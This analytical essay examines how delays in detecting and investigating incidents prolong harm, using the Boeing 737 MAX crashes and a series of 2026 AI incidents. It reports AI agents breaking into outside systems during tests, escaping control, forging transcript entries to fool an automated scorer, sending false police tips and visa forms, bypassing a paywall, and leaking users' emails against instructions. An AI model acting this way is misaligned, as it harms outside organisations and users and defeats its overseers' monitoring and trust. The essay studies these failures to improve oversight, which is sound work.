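While a case waits for an investigator or for evidence, the fault behind it is often still in place and can cause more harm. Delay also distorts the record that managers rely on, so a danger can look smaller than it is, or even seem to be shrinking. Five mechanisms produce these effects. The figures that illustrate them are invented until the Boeing 737 MAX case, and real from there on.

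### The fault keeps running

Suppose a fault recurs at rate *r*, each recurrence has probability *p* of doing serious harm, and the organisation takes time *D* to repair the fault. The expected number of serious harms before the repair is *r* × *p* × *D*. If the recurrences are random and independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − e^(−*rpD*), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose agents escape from a test environment twice a week, and one escape in a hundred does serious harm. The chance of serious harm before the developer fixes the fault is 3.9% if the fix takes two weeks and 21% if it takes twelve.

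That assumes constant activity, which is unusual in AI development. If the number of runs doubles every four weeks, the fault recurs about 81 times in twelve weeks instead of 24, and the chance of harm is 55%, even though each agent is no more dangerous. More than half of those recurrences fall in the last four weeks. Repairing the fault after eight weeks would lower the chance of harm to 29%, so when activity is growing, the last weeks of a delay add the most risk.

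*D* is the time from the first occurrence to a working fix, so it includes the detection lag, the investigation lag, and the time to build and install the fix. A developer that finds the cause in a day but then spends three months on the fix gains very little from the fast investigation.

If activity stays constant, the developer still has a 79% chance of getting through the twelve weeks unharmed. If it does, it may conclude that the wait was safe, which is how normalisation of deviance starts.

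### Recent months look too safe

A register contains only events that somebody has discovered, and recent events have had less time to be discovered. Suppose 10 events happen every week, and the detection lag follows an exponential distribution with an average of 8 weeks. An undiscovered event then has about a 12% chance of being discovered each week, however old it is. The table shows what the register would contain today.

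| When the events happened | Events that occurred | Events known today | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks | 40 | 9 | 21% |
| 4 to 8 weeks ago | 40 | 21 | 52% |
| 8 to 12 weeks ago | 40 | 28 | 71% |
| 12 to 16 weeks ago | 40 | 33 | 82% |
| 16 to 20 weeks ago | 40 | 36 | 89% |
| 20 to 24 weeks ago | 40 | 37 | 94% |

The danger hasn't changed, but a manager who plots the known events will see them fall from 37 to 9 and may credit a safety measure the company introduced last month. Even if the number of events had doubled to 80 in the last four weeks, the register would include only about 17 of them, so the plot would still show a decline.

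Epidemiologists have the same problem, because reports of infections and deaths arrive late. In spring 2020, Sweden published its covid deaths by date of death, and the last few days on the chart always seemed to show a decline. Statisticians correct for this delay by *nowcasting*. They use how long past reports took to arrive to work out what share of recent cases should have been reported by now, then divide the known cases by that share. In the example, dividing the 9 known events by 0.213 gives an estimate of 42, close to the true 40.

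The estimate for the latest period is rough because it magnifies chance variation in the number of events discovered. The estimate would be 28 if the developer had happened to discover 6 events instead of 9, and 56 if it had discovered 12. A developer should therefore publish a range, or wait a few weeks before claiming an improvement.

Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't claimed for yet, which they call *incurred but not reported*. If the number of claims for a typical year grows by half after the year ends, an insurer that has received 200 claims by the end of this year sets aside money for about 100 more. The equivalent for AI incidents would be an estimate in every safety report of how many events from the period are still to be found.

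Both methods assume that future delays will resemble past ones. A large search of old transcripts breaks that assumption because it adds months of old events at once. A register started six months ago contains no detection lag longer than six months, so a developer relying on it will underestimate how many events are still missing. Neither method can count events that nobody will ever discover.

### Cases wait in a queue

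Once discovered, a case enters a queue. Suppose a team can close an average of 10 cases a week. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average time from a case's arrival to its closure is 1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per week), in weeks. That is half a week with 8 arrivals a week and two weeks with 9.5, so about 19% more work quadruples the average time. Above 10 arrivals a week, the backlog grows without limit. At 12, it reaches about 100 cases after a year.

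The model assumes that cases arrive at random, that the work each one needs varies widely, and that the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. Real teams work on several cases in parallel and call in help when they are swamped, so the formula is not a reliable way to predict actual waiting times. But in almost any queue, waits rise steeply as the workload nears capacity. Spare time keeps waits short, so keeping investigators busy 95% of the time can cause long delays, even if it seems efficient to a manager.

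Near misses wait longest because teams investigate harm events first, since those have a victim and perhaps a legal deadline. If 3 of the 9.5 weekly arrivals are harm events and the team always starts those first, harm events take less than two days on average and near misses take 2.8 weeks. If arrivals exceed capacity, nearly the whole backlog will be near misses.

Searching old records can make the backlog much worse. If a search turns up 200 old cases and the team can investigate only two more cases a week than usually arrive, it will need about 100 weeks to catch up. The team may be tempted to clear the backlog by closing most of the old cases unread, which would leave the underlying faults unfixed.

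### Evidence disappears

Logs expire on a fixed schedule, even if nobody has looked at them. With the detection lag from the earlier example and logs that last 90 days, one event in five would be discovered after its logs had expired. If nobody then requested the logs until four weeks after each discovery, the share would rise to one in three.

Investigators of a Boeing 737 MAX accident lost two possible sources of evidence because the recordings weren't saved in time. In January 2024, an improperly installed panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon, according to Flying. Nobody was seriously hurt. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the event. Cameras in Boeing's factory might have shown who had worked on the panel the previous September, but Boeing kept footage for only 30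 days, so it was gone by the time of the accident.

The fault behind an incident may have been in the test environment, or may return in a later model. If the developer has deleted the model involved and its successor behaves well, it is still tempting to close the case.

Memories change as well as fade. An engineer who talks to investigators six months after approving a test has probably read the company's public explanation of what went wrong. She may sincerely remember having doubts about the network settings, but neither she nor the investigators can tell whether she had them at the time.

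### Decisions don't wait

While an investigation is unfinished, organisations keep approving releases, budgets and larger tests based on whatever record they have. Suppose the developer has a rule that it may double its runs if fewer than 20 events occurred in the last four weeks. It knows of only 9, and this undercount leads it to double the runs. In the first example, that would raise the twelve-week chance of harm from 21% to 38%.

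A provisional explanation can influence decisions in the same way. In the six weeks before Anthropic revised its account of its models' break-ins, other developers had more reason to check their network connections than to check their models.

The status "under investigation" is also ambiguous. One manager may take it to mean that the danger is unresolved, and another that somebody is dealing with it. Unless the organisation has a rule about what must stop during an investigation, the activity will usually continue, because someone would have to decide to stop it.

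### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. 132 days later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The period between the crashes is a good test of the five mechanisms because investigators have since published much of what Boeing and the FAA knew and when.

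In both crashes, software called MCAS forced the nose down. It moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, whenever the one sensor it relied on showed the nose pointing too high. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

The same Lion Air jet had also had a near miss with the same fault the day before. The crew switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and flew on to their destination. According to Indonesia's final report, a third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them. The crew didn't record the most alarming symptoms in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them.

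The immediate cause took little time to find. According to the FAA (2022), Indonesian investigators shared the flight data on 4 November, and the FAA decided the next day that it needed to act urgently. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive, which it called an interim action, telling airlines how crews should respond. FlightGlobal notes that neither the directive nor Boeing's bulletin to pilots a day earlier mentioned MCAS.

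The near miss influenced that choice. The FAA concluded from it that an average crew with no warning could work out what was happening and recover using existing procedures. The FAA had evidence from one recovery and one crash, and it gave more weight to the recovery.

### One crew in a hundred

On 3 December, the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond properly. The final report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee gives the life of the fleet as 30 years, while Good Morning America gives about 45.

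The FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019, so the relevant figure for deciding whether to ground the aircraft is the chance of a crash in those seven months, not the fifteen crashes projected over decades. That chance can be roughly calculated. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. The fleet had 387 aircraft in March, about halfway through the seven months, which gives about 226 aircraft-years for the period. The table also shows what happens if more crews fail.

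| Share of crews who fail to recover | Chance of a crash in seven months (30-year life) | Chance of a crash in seven months (45-year life) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the FAA's assumption | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 21% | 15% |
| 50% | 69% | 54% |

On the FAA's assumption, officials could have seen the wait as a small risk for a short time, although aviation normally holds itself to a far stricter standard. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on the first column. If 99 crews in 100 could recover, the chance that either of the first two crews to face the fault would crash was only 2% (1 − 0.99²). Two flights are too few for a reliable estimate, and other crews may have recovered without reporting the fault, but these two were enough to make the assumed 1% failure rate look doubtful.

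Boeing had better evidence from one of its own test pilots, who had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, but real crews also had to cope with a shaking control column and several other warnings at once.

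According to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of a December 2019 hearing, the chairman, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that crews had recovered in one of three activations. The FAA didn't have that count when it made its estimate, because it includes the second crash. The count available then was one recovery in two activations.

### Why the flights continued

The FAA's explanations don't fully agree. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, who took over after the crashes, told the hearing that the agency hadn't known the root cause. In written answers, he said that when the agency issued the directive, it had already decided to redesign MCAS as the permanent solution. Both could be partly true, since the FAA knew what had pushed the nose down but not why Boeing and FAA staff had approved the design. But if the agency had already decided to require a redesign, it knew enough to ask whether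 passengers should fly in the meantime.

In a written statement on the day of the hearing, the FAA said that it had used the December 2018 estimate to validate its directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Boeing told FlightGlobal that an FAA review board had considered the directive and the bulletin sufficient until the software changed. In February 2019, the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio and a colleague as a "one-off". He later said that he hadn't known the details of the estimate.

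Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, increasing the fleet by about 60%. On 30 January, it proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS. The FAA doubted this but agreed to evaluate it in simulator tests on 13 March. The Ethiopian crash happened three days before the tests.

Exposure and decisions made on an incomplete record therefore explain a lot of what went wrong, and lost evidence mattered less. Indonesia's preliminary report of November 2018 contained no analysis, and investigators compiled it before anyone had recovered the cockpit voice recorder, according to a briefing by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2019). But the FAA already had the flight data it needed to identify MCAS. There is also no sign of many undiscovered events like those in the table of detection lags.

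A safety review can be delayed while a draft waits for managers. Before the Lion Air crash, the FAA's certification engineers had never reviewed MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, in detail, according to Insurance Journal (2020). They began a review in January 2019 and had a draft on 8 February. Managers still had the draft when a second 737 MAX crashed in March, and the agency never finished it, according to the final report of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

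A faster review would not necessarily have saved the Ethiopian flight, because the draft had found that Boeing complied with the regulations. Publishing it in February might even have reassured people. The FAA needed to answer the narrower question of whether ordinary crews could recover from the fault with all the alarms going off. It could have put some airline pilots in a simulator in November and had a first answer within weeks. The slow investigation did hide the risk, but a faster one would have helped only if it had tested the assumption that crews could recover, which was keeping the aircraft in service.

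After the second crash, the FAA waited again. By 12 March, China, Britain, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis to do so. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. According to the inspector general's account in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the early data were hard to compare with Lion Air's, and some information suggested that MCAS might not be involved.

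That is a reasonable account of scientific caution, but the other regulators wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that it wasn't. Asking for evidence of safety is the better approach when two new aircraft of the same type have crashed within five months.

The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday. But the process had weaknesses. Its guidance hadn't changed for more than a decade, and the FAA lacked measurements of how pilots react in emergencies. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the result as very precise numbers based on subjective judgements. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended ways to fill the gaps. Calculation can still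 be useful. The December estimate would have been a good warning if it had included a second line showing what happened at 10%.

### Haste has costs too

A fast investigation can lead to an incomplete repair. When the Ethiopian flight crashed, Boeing was working towards a target of 12 April 2019 for its new software, Insurance Journal reports. According to the FAA, the early work concentrated on when MCAS switched on and how it reset. Later reviews covered the larger system that MCAS belonged to, and found a rare computer failure that also required quick action by the pilots, as well as wiring that was too close together. The FAA didn't let the aircraft fly again until November 2020. A fix in April would probably have been better than none, but it would also have let everyone close the case with those problems unfixed.

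Early explanations are often wrong, and people find it hard to give them up. A rushed investigator may blame the last person or program to touch the system, because that is the easiest cause to find. Rushing one case also takes staff away from others, and if an organisation treats every near miss as an emergency, some people will soon avoid reporting them.

Stopping an activity can also do harm. When airlines ground aircraft, some stranded passengers will drive, which is more dangerous per mile. A developer that halts its security tests may learn later than it should that a new model can break into banks. In the illustration of the escaping agents, each week of running carries about a 2% chance of serious harm, so a week's pause is worthwhile, roughly speaking, if that harm would be more than 50 times as bad as the harm from pausing. This makes pausing a routine test an easy decision, but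 pausing a hospital system that patients depend on may be a harder one.

These are good reasons not to rush to name a cause, but much weaker reasons to leave everything running until somebody has found it.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

An *interim measure* reduces the danger while the investigation continues. It can make the fault recur less often, for example by cutting the number of runs. It can also make each recurrence less harmful, for example by disconnecting the network or requiring a person to approve certain actions. If the developer in the first example halved both *r* and *p*, the chance of harm over twelve weeks would fall from 21% to about 6%, and investigators could then take the full twelve weeks.

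Other measures protect the evidence or stop the problem from growing. Even without a theory of what went wrong, a developer can pause log deletion, save a copy of the model, postpone any expansion, and warn others who might have the same fault.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft a day after the door-plug incident, although nobody had been seriously hurt. On 24 January 2024, it approved an inspection that each aircraft had to pass before flying again, and it refused to let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX (FAA, 2024). It also ordered an audit of the production line and began watching more closely for problems in service. The aircraft started flying again before the NTSB reported in February that four bolts had been missing.

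This decision was easier than the one in 2018 because mechanics can inspect a door plug. The fault in MCAS was in the design of every aircraft, so no inspection could have cleared one for flight. The experience of 2019 also encouraged the FAA to act. Even so, it responded to a possible danger without waiting for the investigation to finish.

The November 2018 directive was also an interim measure, and it failed. It relied on crews to recover from the fault, but nobody had tested whether they could. A developer can make the same mistake by telling its agents to stay off the internet while leaving them connected, or by assigning a tired reviewer to approve thousands of actions. Whoever introduces an interim measure should test it against the original event before relying on it.

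Interim measures also tend to stay in place after people stop paying attention to them. Boeing learned in August 2017 that a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft, and it planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. It is safer to give every interim measure an owner and an expiry date. If the permanent repair isn't ready by then, the activity stops unless a named person signs an extension that states the reason.

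## How long did the AI incidents of 2026 take to come out?

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's computer during a hacking test. Anthropic released the finished model in February and didn't discover the break-in until August. OpenAI learned of its incident much faster. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, according to its technical report. By then Hugging Face had noticed and announced the attack, so OpenAI knew there was an attack to look for.

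The table lists the main AI incidents that became public between July and early November 2026.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three more break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
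| Google's Gemini incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, after a press report |
| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
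| Claude files 20 visa applications | May and August, year disputed | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | By 10 October |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission in a British government test | Unclear | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | 4 August |
| OpenAI's agents take over a wiki and other websites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Early September, through Reuters |
| Claude Code sends out users' email addresses | August to October | Users, by late October | By late October | Late October |
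| Claude gets round a paywall on Georgia voter totals | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 25 October, after a press report |

### Nobody was looking

Five of these cases have enough dates to split the delay into parts. Anthropic gives only the month for the January break-in and for the earliest of the three later cases, so the delays for those two are ranges.

| Event | Detection lag | Notification lag | Discovery to publication |
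|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days | 9 to 39 days |
| Earliest of the three later break-ins | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Hugging Face, from the first day | 9 days | None, the victim knew first | 1 day |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| Visa applications, August batch | 4 to 8 weeks, or about 13 months | Roughly 10 days | Roughly 10 days |

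In all of Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew that anything had happened. The evidence wasn't hard to find, since Anthropic found three break-ins in about a day once OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to search. If OpenAI had made its announcement a month later, the break-ins would probably have stayed hidden for another month.

Anthropic conceded most of this in its July report. It wrote that watching the test logs live would have exposed the problem sooner, and that both it and its partner Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It also wrote that, in keeping with a blameless culture, it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible when a company needs its partner's cooperation.

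The delay mattered to the companies whose systems the models had entered. Claude had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and finding pages that required no login. A criminal could have got in the same way at any time during those three months, probably just as unnoticed. Anthropic tried to notify all three companies on Monday 27 July, three days after the discovery, but was still trying to reach the third when it published its report that Thursday.

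### Sixty-seven days into the search

It is less obvious why the Philadelphia tip took 72 days to detect. The model sent it on 18 July, five days before Anthropic began reviewing its records for incidents, so the review was under way for the other 67 days.

Anthropic's review looked for the most severe incidents first. It started with hacking tests, moved on to tests in which Claude was supposed to be online, and only then turned from severe incidents to milder ones, according to the passage of the company's October report reproduced in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Looking for break-ins before false web forms is ordinary triage, and it would be odd to criticise a company for it.

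Anthropic could have reduced the danger from the milder cases without finding them first. It had already cut off live internet access for its hacking tests and some other high-risk ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company extended the cut-off to all internal evaluations in October. The restriction stays until Anthropic confirms that its safeguards and monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A general cut-off on 23 July would have come five days too late to stop the tip, but it would have stopped the test that produced it, which seems to have continued until late September.

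In July, Anthropic had evidence that its models behaved badly when they met real systems unexpectedly. A pause of a few weeks while somebody checked the tests that used live websites would have caused little disruption. The arguments against such a broad measure are that Anthropic had no evidence of trouble in those tests, and that developers use live websites because practice copies are a poor substitute.

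The nine-day notification lag is harder to justify. In July, Anthropic contacted three hacked companies in three days, including a weekend. It may have been slower in October because it had many more organisations to contact, as the cases involved federal, state and local agencies. It may also have treated a message in a spam folder as less urgent, which would be reasonable. The police told the public that the company must stop its models affecting city systems "without the city's knowledge", according to Hindustan Times.

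Anthropic and its critics also disagree about what the model was doing. Anthropic says Claude seemed to be producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The form gives this some support. Claude asked the police to contact it if the information was relevant (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*), but left the name and contact fields blank (NDTV Profit). Someone trying to deceive the police would probably have filled them in.

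Officials haven't explained why the filter caught the message. If the blank fields triggered it, a model that filled them in with an invented name and phone number might have got its tip through to a human reviewer.

### Which August?

The visa applications could have one of the shortest detection lags among Anthropic's cases or the longest, because two accounts disagree on the year in which 19 of them were made. PJ Media, an opinion site, cites a State Department official who dated the 19 to August 2025 and one more to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which draws on foreign press reports, also dates one application to May 2026 but puts the other 19 in August 2026.

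PJ Media is more likely to be right. A reporter who hears "May and August" in October will naturally assume both months were in the current year, but someone is unlikely to add 2025 by accident. Neither outlet is a first-hand source, though. The State Department could settle the question by publishing the dates on the forms.

If the large batch dates from August 2025, Anthropic took about 13 months to discover it, nearly twice as long as for the January break-in. If it dates from August 2026, Anthropic found it within about two months, but the applications would have arrived after Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests and begun its review, when a general cut-off from the live web would have prevented them.

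The White House described Anthropic's October cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, the new federal unit that oversees AI. Anthropic is right that the impact was minimal, but the use was still unauthorized. "Fraudulent" is an overstatement, because fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and in the example Anthropic describes, the model was only trying to complete a practice form.

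### Slow to find out, or slow to tell?

A long delay can also mean that a company knew about an incident and kept quiet. In the clearest example, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other outside websites. According to a later Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident until Reuters made it public.

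This is Reuters' description of its own scoop, and the story gives no explanation from OpenAI. A company might wait because it is trying to identify every affected site, or because publicity could encourage other people to exploit the same weakness. These reasons would be more persuasive if OpenAI had told the sites' owners privately in the meantime, which would have let them check for damage without a public announcement.

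OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unintended ways with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Transluce, an outside AI research laboratory, recorded a failed and rather primitive attack on the Education Department's website. Transluce presumes the agents responsible were linked to OpenAI. The attack did no known damage, so it is a near miss.

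The cases involving Google and the Australian government are harder to judge because it is unclear when Google and OpenAI discovered what had happened. Google confirmed the Gemini incident in September, about four months after it happened, and only after a press report. The Australian government learned about OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, 84 days after the event. These delays alone don't show that either company covered up its incident. Google may have known in May and kept quiet for four months, or it may have discovered the incident in September and confirmed it quickly. OpenAI may have been unaware for most of the 84 days, or it may have spent them deciding what to tell the government.

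To tell these apart, an outsider needs the date of discovery, which usually only the company knows. Even an honest company can choose between several dates. Suppose an automated monitor flags a transcript on 1 August, a reviewer opens it on 1 September, and a manager agrees on 15 September that it shows an incident. The company could call any of these the date of discovery, and choosing the last instead of the first would make the notification lag look six weeks shorter. NHTSA faced the same problem when it asked Tesla which employee first learned of each crash. A company that wants outsiders to trust its dates should publish all three.

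### Disclosing an event without the name

Anthropic's October report described what its models had done but didn't name the organisations involved. Anthropic said that some organisations had asked not to be named, and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, at least until the organisations have had time to fix those weaknesses.

The Georgia case shows a disadvantage of this approach. 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект заобиколи защитата и достигна до данни за избирателите в САЩ* reports that on 25 October, after Axios reported the story, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a payment restriction to get Georgia's voter registration totals. The totals were public, and Anthropic said that Claude had not entered the registration system or changed or extracted any individual voter's record.

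This was probably one of the bypassed restrictions that Anthropic had already described on 9 October without naming the state, so the company hadn't hidden the behaviour. But readers in Georgia couldn't have known that it concerned them. They found out nine days before the midterm elections, from a news story that combined AI, a bypassed restriction and voter data. A plain paragraph naming Georgia on 9 October would probably have caused less alarm, if the state's officials had agreed to it.

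### The warning in the bug reports

Claude Code is Anthropic's assistant for programmers. Unlike the models in the hacking tests, it has users, and some of them publicly reported a fault. Clubic's *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs* describes how the fault arose. The assistant sometimes adds an author's name to the code it writes, and it had been inventing names. To stop this, Anthropic automatically gave it the email address of the user's account, but the assistant then had access to the address during every other task too.

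Some websites request a contact address to identify automated programs. Claude Code sometimes gave these sites its user's address without asking the user. One developer found that it had sent his personal address to the SEC's website nine times, despite explicit instructions not to share the address with outside services. Another found 15 such transmissions across four projects between August and October.

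The first related warning came on 19 April, on the GitHub site where Anthropic collects bug reports for Claude Code. A user complained that the assistant was reusing personal information it had been given for other purposes. Other users then pointed out that it always received their email address and that they couldn't turn this off. Anthropic released its first safeguard on 3 November, 198 days after the first complaint. It tries to intercept commands that would send the address to an outside service.

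Counting all 198 days as delay in fixing this fault would be unfair. The April complaint was about what the assistant wrote, and nobody seems to have reported an address going to an outside website until much later. Popular software also gets many bug reports, most of them trivial. But the users had correctly identified the hazard, which was that an email address was available in tasks that didn't need it. Anthropic could have removed the address from those tasks without waiting for proof of misuse.

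The repair may also have been incomplete. Within a week of the update, two more users reported problems, the first on 5 November. These reports are enough reason to test the safeguard against the original transcripts, though they don't establish that it failed, since people sometimes report old events or run old versions of software.

In this case, Anthropic's customers had described the hazard on a public website, so the company didn't need to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find it. The delay came between receiving a report and acting on it, as it had at Babcock & Wilcox in the 1970s.

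### Where the investigations were slow

Investigation lags are harder to measure because people can disagree about when a cause is well supported. Anthropic published its detailed account of the three later break-ins 47 days after discovering them. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack 37 days after tracing the attack to its agents. Neither period seems unreasonable next to aviation's twelve months, though both accounts left unresolved how the behaviour arose in training.

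The January break-in has had less attention. When Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, it had made only a preliminary assessment, in which it judged the incident no more severe than the other three. Anthropic said this was because it had found the incident much later, and because the model involved was an early version of an older one that had gone through substantially different training. That priority is sensible if the purpose is to improve the next model, but it leaves the incident that stayed hidden longest as the least understood of the four, at least until METR reports on it.

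In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it was analysing the incident in depth. Nine days later, an assessment of the model's conduct was still only planned. This case deserved a faster answer because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A connection left open by mistake was half of Anthropic's explanation for its own break-ins, but it can't be part of the explanation here.

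A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told ABC News that the attack was a serious incident and that the company had taken a series of actions in response, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case could force OpenAI to release records that the investigators it invited never saw. It could also make other companies' lawyers more nervous about publishing a candid account within weeks of an incident.

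### The cases that are missing

Seven of the eleven entries in the first table involve Anthropic's models. Anthropic ran a very large search of its records and published what it found. A company that never searched could have just as many incidents and no entries, so the count is poor evidence that Anthropic's models behave worse than other companies' models.

The lags are also not independent of each other. Anthropic discovered most of its cases in three batches, in July, August and late September, so their detection lags mainly reflect when it ran each search, and an average of them would be nearly meaningless. If Anthropic had run the first search in May, the lag for the April break-ins would have been a few weeks, even with the same models and equally careful monitoring.

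The table's worst gap is the incidents that nobody has discovered yet. If an agent broke into a company's system in October 2026 and the developer took as long to notice as Anthropic did with the January break-in, the company would hear about it around May 2027. The true lags are therefore probably longer than those in the table, but nobody can tell how much longer from these cases alone.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with dates from other records. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about events that could significantly affect their business, but one study that looked for 307 AI incidents in US securities filings could identify only seven, or about 2%. Most incidents are probably too small to matter to investors, and a near miss that caused no loss would hardly ever have to be disclosed.

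## Which reporting rules would bring near misses to light early?

Hardly any law requires an AI developer to report a near miss. Most reporting laws apply only after serious harm, and their deadlines start when the company discovers the event, so they do little to shorten the months before discovery.

As of September 2026, the United States had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Once a listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident matters to investors, it has four business days to tell them. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it sees in a test that leaked no data and cost investors nothing.

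### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and already applies. It sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice does for companies that sign it.

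| Rule | What a developer must report | First deadline | Who receives the report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | Only the deception case |
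| RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National regulators | No |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Serious incidents, which under the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

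California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It would have covered a critical failure of a developer's controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

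### Would they have covered Hugging Face?

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. SB 53 would have required a report by 4 August, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Hundreds of agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but in California loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. The deception clause comes closest to covering the incident, because some agents had forged entries in their transcripts. But their stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could have argued that this didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

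New York's law would have set a deadline of 23 July if it had been in effect, but its similar definition would probably have excluded the incident too. Article 73 wouldn't have applied, since an agent in a hacking test is not a high-risk product. The Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July. GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the EU. It may not have been obliged to, because an unreleased research model had done most of the hacking and the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market.

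OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a stricter deadline would have changed little. The bigger gap was in what the rules required after disclosure. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### What Washington demands, and what it can enforce

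In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying people and repairing the harm was "not optional". It said it wouldn't tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. But the statement named no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no explanation of how anyone would check compliance.

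A White House statement can't by itself create a legal duty to report, but it can influence companies that want federal contracts or fear an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against a company that deceives consumers by hiding known dangers, as CNA notes, and the Justice Department can use existing fraud and hacking laws.

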